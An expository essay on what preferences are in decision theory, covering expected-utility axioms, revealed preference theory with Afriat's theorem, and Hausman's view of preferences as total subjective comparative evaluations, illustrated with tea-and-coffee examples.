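# What preferences are: subjectivist and procedural accounts in decision theory

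## What decision theory assumes about preference, and the question of its foundation

Decision theory studies how agents choose and how they ought to choose, often when they do not know what each option will lead to. Its basic notion is preference. An agent may prefer one option to another or rank the two equally. If an agent's preferences are orderly enough, a theorist can derive numbers from them, called utilities, and describe the agent as choosing the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

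Suppose a waiter offers a woman tea or coffee and she takes the tea. Most people would say that she prefers tea. What makes this true? Her preference might be just the choice itself, or a disposition to take tea whenever both are on offer. It might be a judgement, which she acted on, that tea was the better drink, all things considered. She might have had no preference until the waiter asked. Or her real preference might be for whatever she would want if she had thought it through and knew how the tea would affect her sleep. Which of these is right hardly matters for a cup of tea, but it matters a good deal when she hesitates, answers differently on another day, or has never faced the choice.

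The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. They concern value, belong to an agent, and compare one thing with another. The definition is a sensible start, but it leaves open what kind of state or event an evaluation is. The entry adds that nobody has yet produced a unified treatment that suits every discipline using the word.

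### The preference relation and its axioms

The formal theory can proceed without settling any of this. A ≽ B means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B. She strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. She is indifferent, written A ~ B, when both hold. A and B are options, which can be anything a given theory lets an agent rank, such as drinks, sums of money, acts, or in some versions propositions.

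Two axioms turn these comparisons into a ranking.

- **Completeness:** for any options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. No pair leaves the agent without a view.
- **Transitivity:** if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman illustrates what these axioms achieve with an agent, Jill, who lists a finite set of options on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and ties on the same row. Because her preferences are complete, she can place every option on a row, and because they are transitive, she never has to place the same option on two rows. Any numbering that gives higher rows higher numbers is then an ordinal utility function. If she ranks tea over coffee over milk, the three drinks can be numbered 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 0 and −8.

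Ordinal utilities are not enough when options involve risk. Expected utility is an average, so it depends on the gaps between utilities as well as their order. With purely ordinal utilities, the option with the highest expected utility would often change with an arbitrary choice of numbering. To determine the gaps, the theory requires the agent to rank lotteries too, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. Three more axioms govern these rankings.

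- **Continuity:** if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B and some other lottery between them is worse than B.
- **Independence:** the agent prefers A to B if and only if she also prefers a lottery that gives A with some probability p above zero, and otherwise C, to a lottery that gives B with probability p, and otherwise C. Someone who likes tea better than coffee should like a coin toss for tea or milk better than a coin toss for coffee or milk.
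- **Reduction:** the agent is indifferent between any two lotteries that yield the same outcomes with the same overall probabilities, however many stages they have. This excludes a taste for gambling as such.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these five axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that she ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as great. For a lottery that yields outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected utility is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ). They also proved that u is unique up to unit and zero point, meaning that any other function v that represents the same preferences in this way has the form v = au + b, with a greater than zero. A representation theorem is a result of this kind, which shows that every preference relation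 obeying certain axioms fits a certain numerical description. Frank Ramsey had reached a more ambitious version in 1926, and Leonard Savage later derived probabilities as well as utilities from preferences among acts.

### One elicitation, worked through

Let A be tea, B coffee and C milk, and suppose that the woman in the café ranks them in that order. We can choose the zero and unit of the utility scale freely, so set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. She can choose between coffee for certain and a lottery that gives tea with probability p and otherwise milk. She takes the lottery when p is close to 1 and the coffee when p is close to 0. Suppose that she is indifferent at p = 0.7. The expected utility of that lottery is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so u(B) = 0.7.

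The same method works for options outside the range from milk to tea. If she prefers hot chocolate to tea, and is indifferent between tea for certain and an even chance of chocolate or milk, then half the utility of chocolate must equal 1, so chocolate gets 2. For something worse than milk, such as cold dishwater, we look for a lottery between tea and dishwater that she ranks equally with milk. If that lottery gives an even chance of each, then 0 = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × u(dishwater), so dishwater gets −1.

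The following table shows what remains free and what does not.

| Numbering | Tea | Coffee | Milk | Expected utility of the 0.7 lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 50u + 10 | 60 | 45 | 10 | 45 |
| u squared | 1 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.7 |

The middle row changes the unit and the zero, and the lottery still comes out level with coffee. Squaring preserves the order of the drinks but puts the lottery above coffee, which misdescribes her preferences. The scale works like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so the ratio of two temperatures changes with the scale, but comparisons between differences stay the same. In the same way, it is a fact about this woman that the step from milk to coffee is seven tenths of the step from milk to tea, but not that she likes anything twice as much as anything else.

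This way of measuring an agent's utilities may seem circular, since it assumes that she maximizes expected utility. In his lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz replies that measuring any hidden quantity requires assuming some link between it and what we can observe, and that the method can fail. For example, if an agent prefers tea to coffee but prefers coffee to every lottery between tea and milk, however high the chance of tea, no utility function of the required kind fits her preferences.

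The number 0.7 cannot explain why she is indifferent between the coffee and the lottery, because the theorist chose it to represent that indifference. Hausman makes the general point that utility indicates where an option stands in a ranking and is not something people seek or accumulate. The theorist can still use the number to predict that she will give up the coffee for an 80 per cent chance of tea, if her preferences obey the axioms and do not change. Facts about some preferences can also help to explain others, but such explanations take a preference as their starting point. For example, her preference for tea, together with her beliefs about which café has it, explains why she prefers one café to another.

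### How utility lost its content

Utility originally had a meaning independent of preference. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people should value gambles by the satisfaction that money brings. He measured this satisfaction by the logarithm of a person's wealth, so the same extra sum adds less as the person grows richer. Jeremy Bentham and some later utilitarians thought of utility as a sensation with an intensity and a duration. On that view, preference was derived from utility. To prefer tea to coffee was to expect more pleasure from it, and the expected pleasure explained the choice.

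The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the reversal to Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909. Pareto argued that social scientists should confine themselves to the order in which people rank things, because nobody could accurately measure quantities of pleasure. In 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen argued for dropping cardinal utility (utility for which the sizes of differences are meaningful) from economics, although they still took preferences to be real mental evaluations. Four years later Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without appealing to mental evaluations.

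Von Neumann and Morgenstern reintroduced cardinal utility, but not as a measure of pleasure. Differences between their utilities are meaningful only because the agent's preferences among lotteries determine them. The word "utility" stayed the same, which has caused trouble ever since. In the chapter *Utility*, Schwarz distinguishes two of its current uses. It can mean a person's welfare, as it does in much of ethics, or whatever moves a person to act, which may include duty, terror, love or the good of somebody else. A soldier who knowingly accepts a painful death to save her comrades may maximize utility in the motivational sense while doing very badly in terms of her own welfare.

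Economists and philosophers still disagree about whether the numbers in the theorem have anything to do with welfare. The economist John Harsanyi tried to derive utilitarianism from such theorems, and Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that he had established no link between von Neumann-Morgenstern utility and well-being. Greaves defends Harsanyi against them in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The theory of choice once used pleasure to explain preference, but economists removed pleasure from the theory without adding another explanation.

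### What a foundation would have to supply

Behaviourism and the other doctrines that drove the removal have few defenders now, but Schwarz thinks the critics of numerical utility raised a real question. A pencil is 19 centimetres long, or 7.48 inches, and both numbers represent the same length. Likewise, if a person's utility for some outcome is 5, some non-numerical fact about her must make 5 a correct number to assign. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found part of the answer, which is that this fact is a pattern of preferences. A foundation for decision theory must also explain what makes it true that a person, or any other kind of agent, has a preference.

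The axioms also need a defence. The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A and pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, which leaves her with her original stamp and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that at every stage, whatever she has already paid, she would still give up some sum for the next swap. Donald Davidson argued instead that a relation must be transitive to count as preference, just as it must be to count as "longer than". Both arguments face cases in which people's rankings do seem to break the axiom. In one, a thousand cups of coffee are lined up, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups may be indifferent between every adjacent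 pair and still much prefer the first cup to the last.

Other axioms look weaker still. Completeness requires a ranking between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda, and many sane people have none. Continuity implies that someone who prefers $100 to $10, and $10 to slow death by torture, would accept some gamble between the $100 and the torture in place of the $10. Hausman asks whether refusing would be irrational, and it is hard to see why it would be. How good these defences are depends partly on what preference is. If preferring A means judging it better, transitivity follows from the logic of "better than", as the philosopher John Broome has argued. But if it only means being disposed to pick A, a person could be disposed to pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, so transitivity would need other support.

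Whether preferences are transitive also depends on how the options are described. Schwarz gives the case of Maurice, who would choose Rome over the mountains because mountains frighten him, home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains over home because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle. But Maurice can reply that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative was the mountains and not when it was Rome, so these are two different options. With four options instead of three, there is no cycle. His reply is reasonable, but anybody can remove any cycle by redescribing the options this way, and then transitivity forbids nothing. Broome therefore counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This requires a view about which preferences are rational, which a purely formal theory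 was meant to do without. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, agrees that the axioms don't constrain preferences until something settles which differences count, but thinks that the agent's own commitments can settle it, so Maurice can appeal to cowardice only if he cares about it.

People use decision theory to predict and explain what others do, to assess whether others have chosen well, and to decide what to do themselves. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has argued that no way of filling in the theory's formal core serves all of these purposes. Buchak (2009), reviewing his *Decision Theory and Rationality*, finds that conclusion mostly convincing. Advice has to rest on considerations that the person deciding can use, whereas an outside assessor may appeal to facts she does not have. These purposes can also conflict when choices extend over time. Someone who does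 not want to drink tonight, but knows that she will want to once she is in the bar, could resolve to go and stay sober. An observer who treats her as one agent from afternoon to midnight can praise her for sticking to the plan. But in the bar she has only her present preferences to go on, and she now prefers to drink. In *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, Bermúdez returns to such cases to argue that making the theory more realistic in one respect can make it less so in another.

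Buchak does not accept Bermúdez's further claim that a theory which fails at one of these jobs must fail at the rest. Perhaps a person who frames her problem badly has made some other kind of mistake, which need not count against decision theory. That reply matters for the broader charge that no account of preference can meet all four demands: identify the fact, justify the axioms, fix the descriptions, and serve prediction, explanation and advice together. The difficulties above do not establish this charge, because they arise before any particular account of preference is considered. One account might meet every demand. Or the demands might be too much for any single account, in which case a failure to meet them all would be a poor reason to say that preference has no foundation.

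### "Subjectivist" and "procedural"

Writers on the foundation of preference often use "subjectivist" in one of two senses. In the first, which concerns the source of value, an agent's preferences are her own evaluations and are not subject to any standard of value outside her. Bradley calls a strong form of this view Ethical Subjectivism, on which utilities express tastes and nothing in the world makes those tastes correct or incorrect. The second sense concerns only what rationality can forbid. David Hume held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. In the modern version, which Bradley defends as moderate Humeanism, rationality rules out certain combinations of beliefs, desires and preferences, but does not rule out any single preference because of its content.

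A test case from Derek Parfit separates the two. A man cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday, so he prefers a bad pain on Tuesday to a mild one on Wednesday. Parfit calls this irrational. Bradley answers that the man may well be mistaken, but that being mistaken is not the same as being irrational. One can therefore hold that no preference is irrational because of its content and still believe that some preferences are bad. An Ethical Subjectivist, by contrast, cannot even call the man mistaken, so long as his preferences are consistent. In what follows, a subjectivist account is one that makes the stronger claim, about the source of value.

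"Procedural" is an even broader term. It can describe a view on which an agent has evaluations at every moment, and what matters is the rules by which she revises them. She might change what she thinks of tea as she learns more, for example, with no final set of values behind the changes. The nearest example is Abram Demski's essay *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), which rejects the idea that a rational agent must have a utility function defined over complete states of the physical world.

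Many psychologists think instead that when people are asked what they prefer, they often construct an answer from whatever the question brings to mind. Bradley has some sympathy with this view. He considers a person deciding whether to take up the violin or fencing, and doubts that she is trying to discover her tastes, since whichever she takes up will teach her to appreciate it.

In its third use, the word refers to a procedure that perhaps nobody ever carries out. A person's preferences are those she would reach by reflecting under ideal conditions, with full information and no errors in reasoning. The three views can disagree about the woman in the café. If she has been drifting from coffee towards tea for a month, someone interested in revision will describe the drift and the reasons for it. Someone who believes that preferences are built on the spot will ask how the waiter phrased the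 question. Someone who believes in ideal reflection may conclude that she prefers coffee, even though she has just ordered tea.

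## Preference as choice

On the simplest account, the woman in the café counts as preferring tea because she took it when she could have had coffee. On this view, which economists call revealed preference, a preference ranking summarizes what somebody chooses, or would choose, and nothing in her mind has to correspond to it. Most philosophers of economics reject the view, but it is better than its reputation as a leftover from behaviourism suggests. It also comes with mathematical results that establish exactly when a single ranking can summarize a set of choices.

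### From purchases to a utility function

By the 1930s, the standard theory of consumer demand started from an ordinal ranking and derived limits on how people's purchases could respond to prices. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, recounts that Samuelson set out in 1938 to derive the same limits from a condition on purchases alone, because most economists thought nobody could measure utility.

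The condition is now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. Write p·x for the total cost of a bundle of goods x at prices p. If someone buys x at prices p, and a different bundle y would have cost no more (p·y ≤ p·x), her purchase reveals a preference for x over y. The weak axiom requires that no other purchase of hers reveals the opposite. So if she buys y at prices q, x must have cost more than y at those prices (q·x > q·y).

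Suppose a shopper buys only tea and coffee, and let (4,1) stand for four packets of tea and one of coffee. In January, tea costs $2 a packet and coffee costs $1. In February, the prices are reversed.

| Month | Prices (tea, coffee) | Cost of (4,1) | Cost of (1,4) | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | (2,1) | $9 | $6 | (4,1) |
| February | (1,2) | $6 | $9 | (1,4) |

Each month she pays $9 for one bundle when the other would have cost $6. Her January purchase reveals a preference for (4,1) over (1,4), and her February purchase reveals the reverse. If she always wants more, she can't be indifferent between them either. In January her $9 would have bought (1,7), which is better than (1,4) and so, if she were indifferent, better than the (4,1) she bought. Without the assumption that she wants more, the argument fails, because someone indifferent between all bundles could buy anything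 without inconsistency. A utility function that gave every bundle the same number would then fit all her purchases.

The weak axiom applies only to pairs of purchases, so it doesn't rule out longer cycles. Suppose she buys one packet of tea for $2 when coffee costs $1 and milk $3. Later she buys coffee for $2 when milk costs $1 and tea $3, and then milk for $2 when tea costs $1 and coffee $3. No two of these purchases conflict, but together they reveal a preference for tea over coffee, coffee over milk, and milk over tea. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the axiom to exclude cycles of any length. He showed that the stronger axiom implies everything about demand that ordinal utility theory does, which Samuelson had not managed to show.

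Sydney Afriat's theorem of 1967 applies to the data that economists actually have, a finite list of purchases. Suppose someone buys bundles x₁ to xₙ at prices p₁ to pₙ. Afriat proved that a utility function on which more is better fits all n purchases if and only if there are numbers U₁ to Uₙ, and positive numbers λ₁ to λₙ, such that for every pair of purchases i and j

Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ).

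Uᵢ is the utility of the bundle she bought on occasion i, and λᵢ is roughly what an extra dollar was worth to her then. Such numbers exist exactly when her purchases contain no cycle in which, at some step, she passed over a bundle strictly cheaper than the one she bought. For the tea and coffee shopper, the two inequalities are U₂ ≤ U₁ − 3λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

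Now suppose she had bought (1,4) in January and (4,1) in February, for $6 each time. Neither purchase reveals anything about the other bundle, which would have cost $9. The inequalities hold with both Us at 0 and both λs at 1, and Afriat's construction then yields a utility function. The utility of t packets of tea and c of coffee is the smaller of 2t + c − 6 and t + 2c − 6. Both purchases have utility 0, the most she could have got for $6 in either month. To predict choices they have not observed, economists pick a family of utility functions like this one, estimate its parameters from past choices, and calculate what the person would choose from a new set of options.

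This mathematics does not show that preference is choice. Someone who thinks that preferences are judgements can also use Afriat's theorem, to test whether choices are consistent with one stable set of judgements. Beck distinguishes three things called revealed preference: the mathematical research programme, the claim that economists should use no evidence except choices, and the claim that preferences in economics are nothing more than patterns in choice. Only the last is an account of what preference is, and it is modest because it applies only to economics. An economist who accepts it can still say in everyday conversation that she prefers red wine and mean that she likes it better.

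### Why leave out the causes?

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer revived the view in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (circulated in 2005, published in 2008). They define preferring x to y to mean that one would choose x over y, given the opportunity. According to Moscati's *On the recent philosophy of decision theory* (2021), their reason was that economic models of decision should describe and predict choices, and economists need not study the psychology behind them.

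Johanna Thoma has given this position its most careful defence, and she does not rely on any general doctrine about the mind. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), she points out that people choose in many different ways, including from habit, after long deliberation, on impulse or from a sense of obligation. Psychologists disagree about most of the details. Researchers have also applied decision theory successfully to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. One theory can cover all these cases if preference is a pattern in choice, provided that the agent responds consistently to what it registers about its situation. Defining preference as a considered judgement would exclude pigeons, and perhaps also a customer who has ordered tea every morning for twenty years without thinking about it.

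This is a good reason for economists to leave psychology out of their models. It is a weaker reason for identifying preference with choice. Beck replies that functionalists get the same generality. They identify a mental state by what it does, whatever it is made of, so a person, a pigeon and a committee could all have preferences if something in each of them plays the right part in producing choices. Moscati accepts the benefits that Thoma describes but complains that she does not weigh them against the costs. When people violate the axioms systematically, an economist who wants to know why has to look at the psychology, and Thoma concedes in a footnote that this may sometimes be worth doing. (Her further argument, that people seldom have attitudes to options described as finely as the theory needs, concerns the rival view of preference as judgement.)

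### A preference for the moment

Revealed preference theorists assume that a person's ranking stays the same from one choice to the next. Murray Rothbard, an economist of the Austrian school, rejected that assumption in 1956. He held that an act demonstrates only the preference a person has at the moment of acting. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues, 2026) states this idea in formal logic. A person demonstrates a preference for one end over another at time t if she then performs an action directed at the first while an action directed at the other is available to her.

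We can infer little from this. If the woman takes tea when coffee and milk are also on offer, she demonstrates a preference for tea over coffee and for tea over milk, but none between coffee and milk. In general, one choice among n ends demonstrates n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairwise preferences, so a choice among ten drinks demonstrates nine of 45. It also shows nothing about what she will prefer the next day. The shopper who bought mostly tea in January and mostly coffee in February was not inconsistent, because she preferred different things in different months. Ludwig von Mises, whose theory the formalization sets out, wrote that "constancy and rationality are entirely different notions".

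Rothbard is right that Afriat's test cannot distinguish a shopper with inconsistent preferences from one whose tastes have changed. But under his remedy, no purchase could ever count against her consistency, because a person performs only one action at a time and so can never demonstrate a cycle at a single moment. And no one could use her past purchases to predict the next one without assuming that her tastes will last.

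The formalization also shows how hard it is to do without a ranking that goes beyond choice. Komendarczyk and colleagues posit a strict ranking of all the available ends at every moment, with no ties, rather than defining preference as the record of what a person's acts demonstrate. They require only that the ranking agree with whatever the person's act demonstrates, and they admit that no finite history of choices could certify that it is complete. Following Mises, they call the ranking an instrument for interpreting action and do not suppose that it exists in anyone's head beforehand. But then it is hard to see what could make it true that the woman who took the tea ranked coffee above milk.

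### Beliefs, games and explanations

Hausman has been the most persistent critic of revealed preference. His first objection is that choice depends on belief as well as preference. In an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. They make the same choice despite having opposite preferences.

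Thoma (2020) concedes part of this in *In defence of revealed preference theory*. She accepts that economists must describe the options as the agent sees them, and calls this a limited mentalism. Tony, for example, did not choose Bella Napoli over Vesuvio, because as far as he knew Vesuvio was not an option. As Beck reports her proposal, the description of an option must be consistent with what the agent believes about the option and its consequences, and must include any feature the agent perceives whose presence or absence would change the choice. Thoma thinks economists can describe options this way without taking a view about what motivates anyone.

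Hausman replies that we can no longer tell from watching the two men what they chose, and that finding out what Tony believes requires assumptions about what he wants. Beck asks why the description should include the features that would change the agent's choice and not others. The obvious answer is that they are the ones she cares about, in which case Thoma is relying on information about motives after all. These replies do not refute Thoma's definition, since someone can still say that to prefer an option is to choose it over others as one sees them. But accepting the definition means giving up Samuelson's aim of building the theory on something that anybody could observe.

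The next objection is that people have preferences between outcomes they cannot choose between. In a game where one player moves first, her move rules out some outcomes and the other player decides among the rest. To move well, she has to know how she ranks the outcomes that only he can bring about. Likewise, a voter has preferences about who wins an election, although she cannot choose the winner herself. Moscati notes that critics have found the same problem in Gul and Pesendorfer's own 2001 model of temptation, which depends on preferences between states of affairs that the agent cannot choose.

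If only actual choices count, the difficulty also arises in ordinary cases. Suppose a woman has never had to choose between tea and hot chocolate. If preferring tea means having chosen it over chocolate, she has no preference. If it means never having chosen chocolate when tea was available, she prefers each to the other, since she has never chosen either over the other. Defenders of the view therefore usually appeal to what she would choose. Hausman answers that a hypothetical choice is not a choice. On his account, it is true now that she would take the tea because she is disposed to take it if she believed she could have either, and a disposition that depends on belief in this way is a mental state. Guala agrees that preferences are dispositions of this kind, but thinks that they need not be mental in every agent, since a committee or a robot can have them too.

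The appeal to dispositions works well for the hot chocolate example but less well for the election. A voter may want her candidate to win but refuse to install him if given the power, because he would then not have won. Giving her the choice changes the outcome, so we cannot infer her preference from what she would choose.

Hausman's third objection is that revealed preference makes explanation trivial. If preferring tea just means choosing it, then "she chose tea because she preferred it" means only that she chose tea. Defenders have had an answer since 1949, when the economist Ian Little compared the theory to a map of England, which he thought could explain the terrain even though surveyors draw it only from the terrain. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, develops this kind of answer, on which a theory explains choices by unifying them, that is,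 by showing that they belong to one pattern. This meets the charge of triviality, because a utility function that fits a hundred purchases gives us information about each one that the purchase alone does not.

However, a pattern in past choices can mislead in a way that knowing their causes would prevent. In a case Beck adapts from Thoma, someone drinks coffee on ordinary mornings but would drink tea before an important meeting, to keep her nerves down. If an economist has observed her only on ordinary mornings, a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits every observation but is false as a claim about what produces her choices. A defender of preference as choice can reply that the relevant pattern includes what she would do on other mornings, but the economist has not seen those mornings, and the natural way to find out about them is to ask why she drinks coffee. Hausman makes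 the same point about voting. How somebody voted between two candidates helps to predict her vote between two others only because it is evidence of which policies and personalities she likes.

### Which differences count?

The examples so far have assumed that we can tell when someone faces the same option twice. Amartya Sen described a dinner guest whose choices make this hard to tell. She politely takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but takes an apple when there are two. She has chosen nothing over that apple and then the apple over nothing, which violates the consistency that revealed preference theorists require. Her choices still make sense, because she objects to taking the last apple, so taking it is a different option for her from taking one of two.

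Maurice removed his circle of choices among home, Rome and the mountains in the same way, by counting a cowardly stay at home as a separate option. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, shows that the method works on any cycle. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Replace A with two options, "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". She now ranks "A when the alternative is B" first, then B, then C, and "A when the alternative is C" last. This ranking is transitive. The tea and coffee shopper can use the method too, by counting four packets of tea in January as a different option from four packets in February. Rothbard in effect applies it to everyone when he attaches a date to each preference.

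Something other than the choices therefore has to limit how options are redescribed. Thoma's conditions do not seem to help, because they require an option's description to include whatever would change the agent's choice, and for someone with cyclic choices, that includes which alternative is on offer.

Filipović tests proposed limits on redescription using the case of Herb, an investor whose only aim is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, or Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault. A satisfactory limit should allow Maurice's redescription and block Herb's.

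Broome counts only differences that make a preference rational. He calls these differences justifiers and thinks they must affect how good the outcome is. He also gives an equivalent rule, which allows any distinction but requires people to be indifferent where there is no justifier. Maurice's preferences satisfy these rules if staying home really would be cowardly. Herb's seem to violate them, because a Fiat share pays the same whatever else was offered.

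But the rule is harder to apply than these two cases suggest. Filipović imagines that Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after turning down the real ones. Whether that makes staying home a worse outcome depends on whether Maurice can rationally treat the two ways of staying home as different, which is what the rule was supposed to determine. Feeling silly is unpleasant, but so is Herb's hatred of buying Fiat, so Broome would need a list of the feelings that count.

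A subjectivist cannot accept Broome's answer, because it measures preferences against a standard of goodness independent of the agent. A moderate Humean cannot accept it either, because a requirement to be indifferent between two outcomes rules out particular preferences by their content. Broome concludes that Humeans must allow any pattern of preferences over the options people can actually choose.

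The obvious alternative for a subjectivist is Bradley's suggestion that the agent's own commitments settle which differences count. Herb then fails by his own standards, since he cares only about returns and the alternative on offer does not affect them. Another investor who made the same choices might mind what Fiat is offered alongside, and he would pass. Filipović thinks that any such test is too permissive, because people who choose in circles can usually find some difference that matters to them. That may be true, but a subjectivist who already tolerates Parfit's man with his strange attitude to Tuesdays has little reason to be stricter with the second investor. Transitivity would still constrain people, though only weakly, since it would apply to anyone who admits, when the difference is pointed out, that he doesn't care about it. A revealed preference theorist cannot use this requirement,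 because the two investors make the same choices.

James Dreier proposed another test in 1996, which also relies only on the agent's own preferences. After the redescription, Maurice prefers staying home when the alternative is Rome to visiting Rome, and prefers Rome to the mountains. By transitivity, he must prefer staying home when the alternative is Rome to going mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because the alternative to staying home would then be mountaineering, not Rome. Dreier calls this a non-practical preference, and argues that Maurice can discover whether he has it by imagining the choice without the cowardice. If he would still rather go mountaineering, his preferences are intransitive even after the redescription.

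So redescribing the options commits Maurice to further preferences, which he may not have. Filipović objects that Herb could have all the further preferences he needs. He could sincerely prefer a Fiat offered beside a Renault to a Volkswagen, and then Dreier's test would count him as rational. This shows that the test is lenient, but some people would still fail it. The test creates a more serious problem for revealed preference, because Dreier keeps transitivity from being empty by appealing to preferences that no choice could reveal, even a hypothetical one. Offering Maurice the choice would change one of the options. The same problem arose with the voter who would not install her candidate.

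Filipović would rather stop redescribing options and accept that transitivity is required in some areas of life but not others. Economists who apply Afriat's theorem to shoppers already do something like this. They describe bundles by their quantities and assume that tastes stay the same during the study. When a shopper's purchases fail the test, she may be inconsistent, her tastes may have changed, or she may care about something the description left out. This is a sensible way to study shopping, but to choose a description, economists need a view about what shoppers care about, and they cannot get that view from purchases alone.

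## Preference as an overall judgement

If purchases alone cannot show an economist what shoppers care about, an obvious remedy is to define preference in terms of what they care about. Hausman (2012), in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, argues that preferences in economics are total subjective comparative evaluations. On this view, the woman in the café prefers tea if she ranks it above coffee, taking into account everything that matters to her. She takes the tea because of that ranking. According to Hausman, economists' practice already commits them to this view, even when they say in their writings on method that preference is choice.

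### Four words and five axioms

In *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023), Hausman calls a preference an "evaluation" only in the sense that it is a ranking that influences choice. The ranking may be sensible or silly, lasting or brief. "Comparative" distinguishes preferences from wants, since someone can want tea without ranking it against anything else. "Subjective" means that a person ranks the options as she understands them, so her ranking may change if she learns that the tea is decaffeinated. This leaves open whether her values can be judged by a standard outside her, so someone who rejects subjectivism about value can still accept Hausman's account.

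"Total" has the most content. In ordinary speech people often contrast preference with other motives, as when someone says she would prefer to stay at home but has promised to visit her uncle. In Hausman's sense, if she knowingly goes, she does not prefer staying at home, because the promise counts towards her ranking along with her comfort. Everything that influences her choice, apart from her beliefs and the limits on what she can do, does so through her preferences. A ranking based only on her own enjoyment, or only on the benefit to her uncle, would be partial. But a total ranking need not be careful, and parts of it may rest on a whim.

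Hausman derives this account from the assumptions economists make when they use preferences to explain choices. Besides completeness and transitivity, he lists three that textbooks often leave unstated.

- **Context independence:** whether an agent prefers A to B does not change from one context to another, or with what else is available.
- **Stability:** her preferences stay largely the same during the period the economist is studying.
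- **Choice determination:** she never chooses an option when she prefers another that she knows she can have, and if she prefers one available option to all the others, she chooses it.

Hausman claims that preferences must be the kind of thing of which the five axioms *could* be true. People in fact violate all five, and the axioms do not define preference, since someone with gaps in her ranking still has preferences. Choice determination could not be true of a feeling that never moved anyone to act, so preferences must motivate. It also could not be true of a ranking that left out promises, if promises affect what people do, so preferences must be total. Completeness and transitivity could be true only of comparisons, so preferences must be comparative.

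This argument does not rule out every rival account. A pattern in someone's choices trivially satisfies choice determination, so Hausman needs his separate objections about beliefs and games to rule out revealed preference. He also has to rule out the idea that to prefer something is to expect to be better off with it. Amartya Sen thought this was one of the two main things economists mean by "preference". Hausman imagines Abigail, who prefers that the Republicans regain a majority in the US Senate, although she is rightly convinced that this will not affect her interests. Her attitude is not contradictory, so preference and expected benefit must be different.

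### One scoop or two?

Context independence implies that people can rank only complete states of the world. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on whether he has just eaten a large dinner, has an upset stomach, is on a diet, or is wearing an elegant suit. If his preferences cannot vary with context, he has no preference between one scoop and two as such. But he can rank two complete states that are exactly alike except that he eats one scoop in the first and two in the second.

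Nobody has a complete and transitive ranking of such states. Hausman thinks that, short of having "a remarkably finely tuned gut", the only plausible way to acquire one would be to weigh every competing consideration in advance. He concludes that the axioms describe an idealized agent. They may still be approximately true in a limited setting. Someone choosing among a few shortlisted cars, for example, may be able to rank them all and may keep that ranking until she buys one.

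Economists also need to explain where preferences among actions come from. Otherwise they could explain every choice only by saying that the agent preferred it. They usually derive these preferences from the agent's preferences among possible consequences and her beliefs about how likely each one is. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Hausman mentions investors in a company that settles a lawsuit. Suppose that a share will be worth $30 if the company wins in court and $10 if it loses, and that an investor cares only about expected value. If she thinks the chance of winning is p, the share is worth 30p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 20p to her, so she prefers it to a bond worth $18 whenever p is above 0.4. If the company then settles on terms that make the share worth $15 for certain, an economist can predict that she will switch to the bond, even though her preferences among sums of money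 have not changed.

### Does economics need a definition?

Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, denies both that economists use Hausman's concept and that they should. He reads Hausman as saying that people form preferences by combining many partial evaluations in a long series of mental operations. Angner finds little sign of this view in economic practice and thinks cognitive science has more or less refuted it as a description of people. He adds that the economists who built the standard theory after the Second World War explicitly refused to explain where preferences come from. Moscati has made similar criticisms and thinks economists are closer to Hume in practice, treating preferences as primitive, unsophisticated desires.

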